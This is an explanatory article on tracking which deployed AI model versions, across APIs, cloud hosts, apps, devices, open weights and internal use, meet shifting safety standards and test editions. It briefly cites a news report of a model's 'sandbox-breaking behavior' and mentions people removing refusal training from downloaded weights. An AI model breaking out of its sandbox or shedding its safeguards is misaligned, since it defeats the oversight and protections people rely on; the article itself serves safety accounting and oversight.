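# Tracking which deployed AI model versions meet current safety standards

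## What is being tracked, and for whom

Tracking AI model versions against safety standards means recording whether each deployed version passes the safety tests and has the protections that its developer or a regulator currently asks for. The tests check, for example, whether a chatbot helps with requests about weapons or drugs, and how easily a determined user can talk it out of refusing.

Tracking is complicated because developers sell many models and replace them quickly. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists seven general-purpose models in the GPT-6 generation released between 3 September and 17 November 2026. People reach the same model through a chat app, another company's cloud service, or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Developers also adjust the software around a model between releases, and they revise the tests used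 to evaluate it.

### The layers of a deployed system

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and a computer uses them to produce text piece by piece. People use the model through a deployed system, which includes the weights and everything else involved in producing a reply. When someone types a question into a chat app, for example, the app puts it after a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. A classifier, a separate program that recognises dangerous requests, may check the question and block it. A router selects which model answers. That model writes its reply under settings that control, for instance, how random its word choices are, and it may use tools such as web search. Another classifier may check the reply before the user sees it.

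*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes developers make after release into three layers. The model layer covers the weights, including any quantization, which stores them at lower precision to save memory and cost. The system layer covers prompts, classifiers, tools and routing. The last layer covers differences between surfaces, which are the routes by which people reach a model.

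Two surfaces can therefore serve identical weights and behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an example. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of replies that did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app, with a near-final version of the app's system prompt. Roughly one request in 19 got a harmful reply through the API, compared with one in 210 on claude.ai.

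The ranking of models also changed, with Fable 5.1 last of five Claude models on the API but second of four on claude.ai, 0.01 percentage points behind the leader. Neither result exactly matches what customers experience, because Anthropic ran these tests without its additional production safeguards, such as real-time monitoring. Anthropic also made its grading deliberately strict. Many of the replies it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail.

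Safeguards can also change which model answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share one set of weights. The general public gets Fable, which has strict classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, where those limits are looser. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 responds if the subject is cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 responds if it is biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The user then gets an answer from an older model than the one they chose, with its own test history. Fable 5 already worked this way when Anthropic launched it in June 2026, with Opus 4.8 as the substitute. Anthropic estimated at the time that the safeguards would trigger in under 5% of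 sessions on average.

A host, a company that serves other developers' models, makes further choices. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI publishes the precision at which it runs OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, which hosts the same model, does not. Abraham and Bucknall document both differences but do not measure how much either one changes a safety score, so it is unclear how much they matter in practice.

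### Versions, snapshots and aliases

A model version is a particular trained state of a model. A product name can cover more than one version. For example, on 28 May 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API but kept the product's name.

A snapshot is a version with a fixed identifier that the developer says it will not change, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, where the last eight digits are a date. An alias is a name that the developer can point to a different version over time. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same pattern but is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. Anyone who compiles a list of versions therefore has to know each generation's naming rule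 to classify them all correctly.

OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias for whichever model ChatGPT is currently using. OpenAI moved it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a test result from September was two updates out of date by the end of November. Pinning, which means calling one snapshot instead of an alias, prevents this. For example, a bank that writes claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 into its software has pinned its model. A customer of chat-latest cannot do the same, since OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page lists no fixed snapshot behind the name.

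Pinning a model version fixes less than it may seem to. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights behind an identifier unchanged, but notes that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which sometimes causes small differences in behaviour. This exception matters a lot for safety tracking because classifiers provide much of the protection. OpenAI supplied another example on 25 September 2026, when it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, three days after their release. It kept both names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A silent update is a change in behaviour that the developer does not publicly tie to a named version and date. This fix was not a silent update, because OpenAI announced it with the model names and a date.

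One version can also have several names. Claude Haiku 4.5 is claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 on Anthropic's API and claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google Cloud, and Amazon's hosting service Bedrock adds a prefix and a suffix to the dated name. On Microsoft's Foundry, users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code enter a "deployment name" instead, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. Somebody has to match these names before anyone can count the versions in service.

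Most public evidence about a version's safety comes in a system card, the developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards, usually issued at release. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, describes such cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy their systems. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Developers may also add to a card later. OpenAI posts addenda on its *Deployment safety* page, including a 29 October 2026 addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card.

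### Three moving parts

Checking whether a model version meets the current safety standard means knowing three things: what the developer or host is serving, what the standard requires, and what the evidence covers. Each can change while the other two stay the same.

The safety standard changes over time, as the served system does, so an old model can stop meeting it without any change to its weights. The current standard is the set of tests, thresholds and required safeguards that a developer or regulator applies on a given date, and developers revise their tests often. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic replaced its multi-turn test of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) with a broader one of sixteen scenarios, and a model that helps only part of the way towards a harmful outcome now fails. Anthropic also warns that scores for older models differ from those in earlier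 cards because of routine updates to the tests.

Evidence always applies to one version under one set of conditions, which may differ from the version and conditions in service. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version errs on the side of caution when assessing whether the model could speed up AI research, but it doesn't show how the released version responds to a request for a poison.

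### A working record

A record that copes with all this needs one row for each version on each surface. The row gives the identifier, the safeguards in place, the edition of the standard behind the latest test result, the date and source of that result, and a status. Where blocked requests go to another model, as with Fable 5.2, the row should name that model as well. Five statuses are enough:

- Passed the current edition: the version, on this surface and with these safeguards, met the standard now in force.
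- Passed only an earlier edition: it met a previous standard, and nobody has run the present one on it.
- Failed: the latest test on record fell short of the edition it applied.
- Not tested: no result exists for this version on this surface.
- Served version unknown: nobody keeping the record can say which version answers. This status overrides the others, because a test result has nothing to attach to.

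The two rows below are for an invented model, Heron 3. Its developer brought in a new edition of its standard in September 2026.

| Surface | Identifier | Safeguards in place | Edition applied | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chat app | heron-3-20260610 | Safety system prompt; input and output classifiers | September 2026 | 18 September 2026, developer's test on the app | Passed the current edition |
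| Cloud host | heron-3-20260610 | Host's content filter; no system prompt | March 2026 | 12 June 2026, developer's test on the host | Passed only an earlier edition |

The rows for the host and the chat app cover the same Heron 3 weights. Suppose the March edition required harmless replies to 94% of dangerous requests, and Heron 3 scored 95% on the host. The September edition requires 98% and uses new questions, and Heron 3 scored 99% on it in the chat app, where the system prompt helps. The host's row keeps its status until somebody runs the September tests there, because the 95% comes from the old questions and may not carry over to the new ones. If the host then replaced the snapshot with an alias and did not disclose where it pointed, the status would become "served version unknown", whatever the earlier results were.

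### Who needs the record and what each can see

The developer has the most information, including the weights, the prompts, the classifiers and its own unpublished test results. It uses the record mainly to see which rows fall short when a new edition of a standard comes into force, and to decide which of those models to retest, repair or withdraw. It sees less when a model runs further from its own systems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says customers can get the model in Anthropic's own apps, on its API and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic manages some of these arrangements and the cloud company manages others. Where the cloud company is in charge, the developer presumably depends on it to report any added filter or changed setting.

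A host knows which version it has loaded, at what precision and behind which filters, but it may know only as much about the developer's testing as the developer publishes or passes on. It needs the record to list the safeguards that the developer's results depended on, because a pass that relied on a system prompt is weak evidence that a service without one would also pass.

A product builder, a company that puts someone else's model into its own software, can see the model's identifier. Anthropic's *Get a Model* documents a function that builders can use to look up which version an alias currently refers to. The answer is the developer's own statement, though, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to confirm such statements at any of nine developers. Builders also cannot see hidden system prompts or changes in hardware and precision. *Foundation Model Versioning*, by FINOS, an open-source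 foundation for the finance industry, treats these as an operational risk because a firm that cannot reproduce an earlier output will struggle to explain to an auditor a decision that relied on it. Builders therefore need pinned versions and notice of changes. They should also add their own entry to the record, since their prompts and tools make the finished product another surface that nobody else can describe.

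A regulator needs every row, from every developer, in a form it can check, but without special powers it sees the least. None of the seven developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample with both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses, so an official who tests the chatbot cannot safely apply the result to the API version in a hospital's software. Outsiders also cannot yet link a published test result to the model a developer is serving, so the official has to take the developer's word or use whatever legal power exists to inspect the developer's systems.

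## Listing every model version in service

An inventory starts with the developer's own API, which has the best documentation. It then covers the developer's consumer apps, cloud hosts, products built by other companies, devices, downloaded copies of the weights, and finally models that only the developer's staff can use. Every entry needs a date because the versions available in each place change within weeks.

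### The developer's own API

Developers commonly let a customer's software request a list of available models. OpenAI can include a shutdown date with each model on its list. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes a similar service that returns every available model with its capabilities and its line, such as Opus. Whoever compiles the inventory should run this request, save the results with the date, and compare them with the deprecation page, where the developer announces retirements. OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it has announced the retirement, but customers can keep using it until the shutdown date, so deprecated models still need a row in the inventory.

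The inventory should record the snapshot behind each alias, which takes extra work. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine developers publish a central table matching aliases to snapshots. They also traced the alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so an undated entry for it could refer to any of the ten.

Official pages sometimes contradict each other or themselves. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's overview listed 21 models in its full table, including Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had retired from its API between June and August. OpenAI's *All models* marked GPT-4o Audio as shut down on 23 November, though five days earlier OpenAI's *Deprecations* had listed its shutdown date as 20 January 2027. In August, *Deprecations* listed an old snapshot, gpt-4-1106-preview, under two shutdown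 dates seven months apart.

Reference pages for programmers are less reliable for counting models in service, because they list names that a customer's code may contain, whether or not those names still work. OpenAI's *Shared* has 92 names under its heading for chat models, and a wider list on the same page includes o1-pro, which OpenAI shut down on 23 October. When pages conflict, a test request can often show whether a model is still available. Anthropic's API, for example, returns an error for a retired model.

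Some versions are missing from every public list. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. Each fine-tuned version behaves differently and may need its own safety tests. OpenAI closed this service to new customers in May 2026, but existing fine-tuned versions keep working until OpenAI shuts down the model they are based on. OpenAI also offers some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Only OpenAI knows how many versions are still in use under these two arrangements.

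### How many text models were in service in late 2026

The table counts models that write text or code and that customers could call through the developer's own API on the date shown. It includes deprecated models that still worked.

| Developer | Date | Versions in service | Oldest version and its release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 November 2026 | At least 31 (17 active, 14 deprecated) | GPT-4o mini, 18 July 2024 |
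| Anthropic | 17 November 2026 | 19 (17 active, 2 deprecated) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 |
| Google | 1 June 2026 | 7 (5 stable, 2 preview) | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 17 June 2025 |

The count leaves out models for images, audio, robotics, content moderation and embeddings (which turn text into numbers for search). It also leaves out fine-tuned versions, downloadable weights, the alias chat-latest, and OpenAI's specialised models for cybersecurity and life sciences.

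OpenAI's model list has 30 names that fit this description. They cover at least 31 snapshots because "GPT-4o" covers two, from August and November 2024, according to the deprecation page. Other names may also cover more than one.

The oldest product does not always include the oldest version still in service. GPT-4o dates from 13 May 2024, two months before GPT-4o mini, according to endoflife.date, a community-run site that tracks when software goes out of support. But OpenAI had scheduled that first GPT-4o snapshot for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and in November it was no longer listed among the pending shutdowns. That leaves GPT-4o mini as the oldest version in service.

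The count of 19 for Anthropic comes from its *Model deprecations*, and the release dates come from endoflife.date. The total counts Fable and Mythos separately because their safeguards differ. If the two share weights in all three generations, the 19 names refer to 16 sets of weights.

endoflife.date has only 18 Claude models in service. The missing one is probably Claude Mythos Preview, since Anthropic deprecated a model on 9 June 2026, the day it launched Mythos 5, and had not set a retirement date for it. The site also makes Claude Haiku 4.5 look retired. Anthropic had promised to keep Haiku 4.5 until at least 15 October 2026, and the site turned that minimum into an end date. Anthropic still listed the model as active a month later, so anyone who copied the site's date would drop a working model from the inventory.

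The date in a model's identifier is not a reliable guide to its release date. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, but its identifier ends in 20251101.

Google's figure is much older than the others and cannot be used as a November count. It comes from Google's *Gemini deprecations*, last updated on 1 June 2026, and excludes four Gemini 2.0 identifiers whose shutdown date was that same day. Three of the seven models it includes could have been shut down from 16 October onward. Google has also added models since June. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of Google's announcements, lists Gemini Decision 1 on 11 November and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in a later entry.

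OpenAI and Anthropic together had at least 50 text-model versions in service on their own APIs in November. The oldest had been in service for 28 months. If both companies revised their safety tests, they would have about 50 versions to retest on those APIs alone. The number will change soon, because OpenAI plans to shut down six of its 31 versions on 11 December 2026 and five more on 14 January 2027, and new releases keep arriving.

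### Consumer apps

For a chat app, an outsider can record the product name in the app's menu, the subscription tier and the date, but usually not the model snapshot. Of the seven chatbot developers that Abraham and Bucknall checked, only Mistral includes chatbot model updates in the changelog it publishes for developers.

OpenAI says chat-latest points to the newest model in ChatGPT for Plus and Pro subscribers. That description does not establish which model a free user gets, or which model answers when a subscriber picks an older one.

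A developer can keep a model in its app after removing it from the API, or do the reverse, so API retirement dates do not show which version an app serves. Most apps should be listed as "served version unknown" until the developer provides the identifier. The developer can get it from its routing records, which should also show whether different users are getting different versions as part of an experiment.

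### Cloud hosts

A model released on several platforms can add several rows to the list on its first day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* names five platforms that offered Fable 5 from 9 June 2026, including three that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The platform a model runs on determines who decides when it is retired. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the platforms it operates: its own API, Claude Platform on AWS, an Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry. Amazon Bedrock and a separate, Google-managed service on Google Cloud have their own dates. A company that buys Claude from Amazon could be on either schedule, so an inventory entry that lists only "AWS" is too vague to show which one applies.

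Abraham and Bucknall documented two large differences:

- Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.
- The Canadian developer Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 from its API on 15 September 2025, but Bedrock's end date was 19 August 2026, 338 days later. Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice explaining the difference.

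Anthropic's deprecation page confirms the April date for Claude 3 Haiku. The evidence for the two Bedrock dates is weaker because both were still in the future when Abraham and Bucknall published. Those dates show how long Amazon planned to keep the models, but Bedrock may have stopped serving them earlier or later.

Amazon's terms make gaps like these likely. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 9 June 2027 as the earliest end date, the same as Anthropic's. But AWS promises a "legacy period" of at least six months before a model's end date, while Anthropic promises customers 60 days' notice. If both companies started the process on the same day, the model would stay on Bedrock about four months longer, close to the gap for Claude 3 Haiku.

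It is easy to miss a version that a cloud host keeps serving long after the developer has retired it. The developer may have stopped testing it, and someone who checks only the developer's API will conclude that it is gone. The remedy is to check each host's own list, such as AWS's *Anthropic* page for the Claude models on Bedrock. Google Cloud has a table of Gemini versions, with release and retirement dates, separate from the one for the Gemini API. Promotional pages are less dependable. When Claude Haiku 5.5 came out in October 2026, Amazon was still directing customers to information about Opus 4.1 on Bedrock, two months after Anthropic had retired it from its own API. This is a reason to check whether Bedrock still served Opus 4.1, not proof that it did.

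A host's control panel can also omit models that are still in service. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, removes a model from its control panel seven days before retirement but continues to serve it through the API. Groq, by contrast, automatically sends requests for some old Llama models to newer ones, as Abraham and Bucknall note, so a reply to a request for an old version doesn't prove that the version is still running.

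Only the host knows how many customers still use each version, and it may have made private agreements to keep a version available. The developer should ask the host for the customer counts and any such agreements when compiling its own record.

### Products built by other companies

Customer-service bots, coding tools and medical note-takers often run on another company's model. An outsider might learn the model developer's name from a privacy policy or press release, but seldom the exact version. The company that built the product knows which model identifier its software calls, although a large company may have dozens of teams choosing their own models. Anthropic lets customers export their API usage by model, which helps them find teams that still use an old version.

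A builder can keep this information in an AI bill of materials. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, which companies use to find every product containing a faulty component. An AI bill of materials also lists models and, often, the data used to develop them.

Two common formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the software-security non-profit OWASP. In 2023, CycloneDX 1.5 added a component type for machine-learning models. An entry can include a model card with test results, intended uses and known limitations. SPDX 3.0 added an AI profile in 2024, with fields including a model's training, limitations and safety risk.

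Suppose a company sells an appointment assistant to clinics and runs it on the invented model Heron 3 from the previous section, through a cloud host. Its bill of materials would list the model's developer and the exact identifier, heron-3-20260610. The company can list the host's name and the address its software calls in CycloneDX's section for outside services, and add its system prompt's version as a custom property. If Heron's developer later finds a fault in that version, the company can search its bills of materials for the identifier and find every affected product.

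A bill of materials reliably identifies the model version in service only if the builder has pinned the model. A builder normally produces the bill when it builds or releases the software, so an entry that names an alias goes out of date as soon as the developer points the alias to a different version.

For a file that the builder holds, the bill can include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. The builder never receives the weights of a remote model, so it cannot calculate a hash and has to rely on the identifier that the developer or host reports. Even if the bill is complete, somebody still has to check whether the product meets the current standard.

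There is less public evidence about the safety of AI products than about the safety of models. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., February 2026) examined 30 AI agents, products that can carry out multi-step tasks with tools. It found system cards written for the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

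By comparison, Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of nine model developers publish safety measurements. The comparison is rough because the two samples cover different companies and the index describes products as they were in 2025. Companies may also have run tests without disclosing them. On public evidence, though, the inventory would list most of these products as "not tested", even if they use a model with a long system card.

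### Devices and downloaded weights

Phones and laptops can run small models without a network connection, as some Android phones do with Google's Gemini Nano. A device that sends its requests to a remote model is listed under the surface that answers them. An owner can sometimes find the model's version in the settings or the files, and the manufacturer may announce new versions in release notes. Only the manufacturer can estimate how many devices have each version, and its figures will lag because a phone that has been switched off for months keeps its old version. The inventory should therefore list every version that may still be installed on a working device, along with the newest one.

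Downloaded weights are easier to identify but much harder to count. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people run, change and redistribute them. Anyone can download the files and compare hashes to check whether two copies match, but no one, including OpenAI, can see every computer that runs them. If OpenAI stopped distributing the files, people could still use the copies they already have, so OpenAI can't set a date when these versions go out of service.

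People modify open weights, sometimes to remove refusal training. Each modified copy is a new version, and the original's test results may not apply to it. A workable inventory has a row for each official file, rows for known hosts and widely used modified versions, and a note that the rest are unknown. It shouldn't treat the number of downloads as the number of copies in use, since one person can download a model many times and never run it, or download it once and serve it to thousands of people.

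### Models used only inside the developer

A developer's staff may use a model for months before its public release, so a safety test done just before release comes too late to cover that use. Some models are never released. Employees can use these internal models to write code, run experiments or help train the next generation. The inventory should include them because they may have access to valuable systems, including the company's source code, and may run with fewer safeguards than a public product.

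Outsiders mostly learn about internal versions by accident or when the developer chooses to mention them. For example, according to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports some dangerous-capability scores as the highest result across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. The card shows that these versions existed, but outsiders cannot query them or tell which one produced a given score. Gaps in version numbers are another clue. OpenAI's November list includes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra, and does not explain why.

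The developer can keep a much better record. For each internal version, it should note the identifier, the date staff first got access, who can use it, which tools and company systems it can reach, and which safeguards are on. It should also separate the versions employees use for everyday work from the many intermediate snapshots from training. A stored but unused snapshot is not in service, but it needs a row as soon as somebody connects it to the company's code or gives a team access.

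## Fixing which safety standard counts as current

Each row of the inventory has to identify the edition of the standard it uses by version number, or by date if the edition has no number. An entry that just reads "current" goes out of date as soon as the developer issues a new edition.

A developer's standard is usually spread over several documents. A policy sets out which capabilities are dangerous enough to need extra protection, other reports describe the protections in place, and system cards give the test results. The developer can change any of these without changing the others.

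### Nine editions of one policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people build biological weapons. Anthropic published the original in September 2023 and three revisions by May 2025. It then rewrote the policy as edition 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, and released four more editions over the next 134 days: 3.1 on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April, 3.3 on 26 May and 3.4 on 8 July. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025 under edition 2.2, stayed in service through all five.

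Some of these editions affect a model's status much more than others. Edition 3.2 gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, but did not change the danger thresholds, so a conclusion reached under 3.1 should carry over. Edition 3.3 revised the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, so anyone relying on an earlier finding that a model fell below that threshold needs to check it against the new wording.

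Edition 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decided that a model would not cross it if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Some readers might therefore have placed a model with unchanged weights and test results above the threshold in June and below it in July.

Anthropic publishes each edition on or before the day it takes effect and records what changed. Whoever keeps the inventory can use that changelog to mark only the rows that a new edition affects.

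The record needs one entry for the policy edition and another for the test edition, because the tests can change while the policy edition stays the same. Early editions of the policy named some of the tests. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) says it had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with ones it considered better, and that on one reading it should have amended the policy too. Edition 2.0 stopped relying on tests specified in advance because, Anthropic explained, its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

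The policy pairs each threshold with two lists of protections: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. A record of the protections Claude models must have should use the first list. For chemical and biological weapons that already exist, that list includes access controls and classifiers at least as robust as the company's original ones. Anthropic may change the details and promises to publish updates in its Risk Reports, so the latest report is the place to look for the protections now in force.

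### What Anthropic's Risk Reports cover

A system card describes a release, while a Risk Report assesses the risks from Anthropic's models together on a stated coverage date. Under edition 3.4, that date can be up to 30 days before publication. The report must include every model publicly deployed on that date, however old. It must also include any internal model that Anthropic decides could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

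For each model covered, Anthropic must give test results and describe the protections in place. It must then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It can analyse similar models as a group if it gives a reason for grouping them.

Under these rules, the report covers old models, but Anthropic does not have to run new tests on them. It could list Sonnet 4.5 with results from 2025 and still comply. The policy also does not specify whether "publicly deployed" includes a model that Anthropic has retired from its own API but a cloud host still serves, as Amazon planned to do with Claude 3 Haiku.

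Anthropic commits to a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report's coverage date is 30 days before publication and the next report comes six months later, the list of models could be seven months old before Anthropic replaces it. In 2026 the company released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in a little over five months.

Anthropic promises a separate analysis between regular reports in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish. Both situations concern new and stronger models, so if an older model's protections turned out to be weaker than Anthropic had described, the policy would generally let the company wait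 until the next regular report to disclose this.

External review is mandatory only when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their disagreements. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that check does not assess whether the models are safe.

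### OpenAI's framework and the models it already serves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) plays a similar role. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level.

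The framework applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger level whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a safeguards report. A model that stays unchanged gets no scheduled re-examination. Two other commitments could still lead OpenAI to look at it again:

- OpenAI treats any single capability test as a minimum estimate, because people keep finding better ways to get results out of a model. It promises to reassess its evaluations as those methods improve.
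- If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will review whether they are sufficient.

The framework gives examples of changes that bring a model back under review, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The examples do not include the release of a stricter edition of the framework.

It is also hard to say which edition applied to OpenAI's newest models in autumn 2026. When OpenAI published version 2, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. That post's link to the framework still led to the April 2025 announcement.

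Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI discussed the required safeguards in its post of 1 September. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices. Version 2 appears to have remained the latest numbered edition while OpenAI was already following newer rules. An accurate entry for Astra would name both version 2 and the September post.

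OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal requirements, including those of the European Union's AI Act. According to OpenAI, it overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework* but may define catastrophic risk differently. It also depends on computing power thresholds that the *Preparedness Framework* does not use, so a model could fall under only one of the two. Anthropic likewise handles legal duties in separate documents. An entry such as "OpenAI, current edition" could refer to either OpenAI framework, so the record should also name the document.

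### Where OpenAI publishes its results

OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub for test results in May 2025 and now posts its system cards and addenda on *Deployment safety*. OpenAI describes the site as a place to share how deployed models perform in evaluations, but the updates on its front page cover particular models, such as ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1. OpenAI files some of them under another model's name. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra appears in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

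Someone who wants to know how an older model does on today's tests has to look in the cards for newer models. OpenAI often tests a new model's predecessors for comparison. The card for GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, also includes scores for GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI tested the latest version of each earlier model and warned that the scores might differ slightly from those it published at launch.

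These comparisons are valuable because they apply one edition of a test to several generations of models. They also show that a newer model can score lower than an older one. GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable replies to 82.7% of the test prompts about hateful content, compared with 92.3% for GPT-5.1 Instant, although it scored higher on non-violent wrongdoing (95.7% compared with 90.7%). OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it adds around the model, so the figures understate the protection that a deployed system with those safeguards provides.

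The comparisons cover only the models that OpenAI chooses to include. The GPT-5.5 Instant table has no column for GPT-4o, which customers could still call through the API in November 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to publish its findings under the *Preparedness Framework* with each frontier release. Under that schedule, OpenAI publishes results for every major new model but updates those for an old model only when it needs a comparison.

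### How a replaced test can change a model's standing

In OpenAI's standard disallowed-content evaluation, a model receives requests for material that the company's policies forbid, such as hateful content or advice on committing crimes. Another AI model grades the replies, and the score is the percentage not judged unsafe. By August 2025, recent models were scoring close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the test as "relatively saturated", meaning that scores were too high to be a useful measure of progress.

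OpenAI had already built a successor called Production Benchmarks. Its conversations resemble real use and often include several exchanges, so the harmful request can be less obvious. OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing results from the old set.

For a short time, OpenAI published scores on both the old and new sets. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives both scores for the same four models. The table shows three of the categories, with the old set's score first.

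| Model | Help with violent wrongdoing | Help with non-violent wrongdoing | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% → 63.3% | 98.3% → 57.3% | 100% → 93.9% |
| o4-mini | 100% → 84.5% | 99.1% → 65.8% | 99.0% → 86.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% → 81.7% | 100% → 69.2% | 100% → 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% → 74.4% | 98.3% → 65.6% | 97.1% → 86.6% |

The old set showed no difference between the models on violent wrongdoing, while their scores on the new set differ by more than 21 percentage points. Some rankings also reversed. On the old self-harm category, GPT-4o scored 100% and gpt-oss-120b scored 99.5%. On the new set's prompts asking for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 73.5% and gpt-oss-120b scored 91.0%.

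OpenAI gives no pass mark for either set. If a developer required at least 90% in every category of the old set and at least 80% in every category of the new, harder one, all four models would pass the old test and fail the new one without any change to them. GPT-4o would score below 80% in four of the eleven new categories, o4-mini in three, gpt-oss-20b in two and gpt-oss-120b in one.

In a later card, OpenAI explained that it had built Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates do not represent average use. GPT-4o's 63.3% therefore does not mean that it gives harmful help with more than a third of violent requests in everyday use.

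This choice of cases may also account for part of the gap between older and newer models. If OpenAI collected conversations that GPT-4o handled badly, GPT-4o would do worse on them than a model with different weaknesses. OpenAI has not broken down the failures in the set by model, so the size of any such effect is unknown. The failures are still real, and users could run into them.

Scores on the new set can also differ from one publication to the next. On threatening hate speech, o4-mini scores 79.5% in the gpt-oss card of 5 August 2025 and 72.4% in the GPT-5 card published two days later. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that it tested the latest versions of existing models and that values may vary slightly from those published at launch, but it does not explain this difference. If the pass mark were 75%, o4-mini would pass based on the gpt-oss card but fail based on the GPT-5 card.

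The contents of Production Benchmarks have changed too. After GPT-5's launch, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health and warned that these tests might change. Later cards have a table headed "Production Benchmarks with Challenging Prompts" that uses somewhat different categories. A Production Benchmarks result from August 2025 doesn't cover the subjects OpenAI added later. Since the name stayed much the same, the record should identify the test by the date of the card and list the categories it covered.

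### Three rules for choosing an edition

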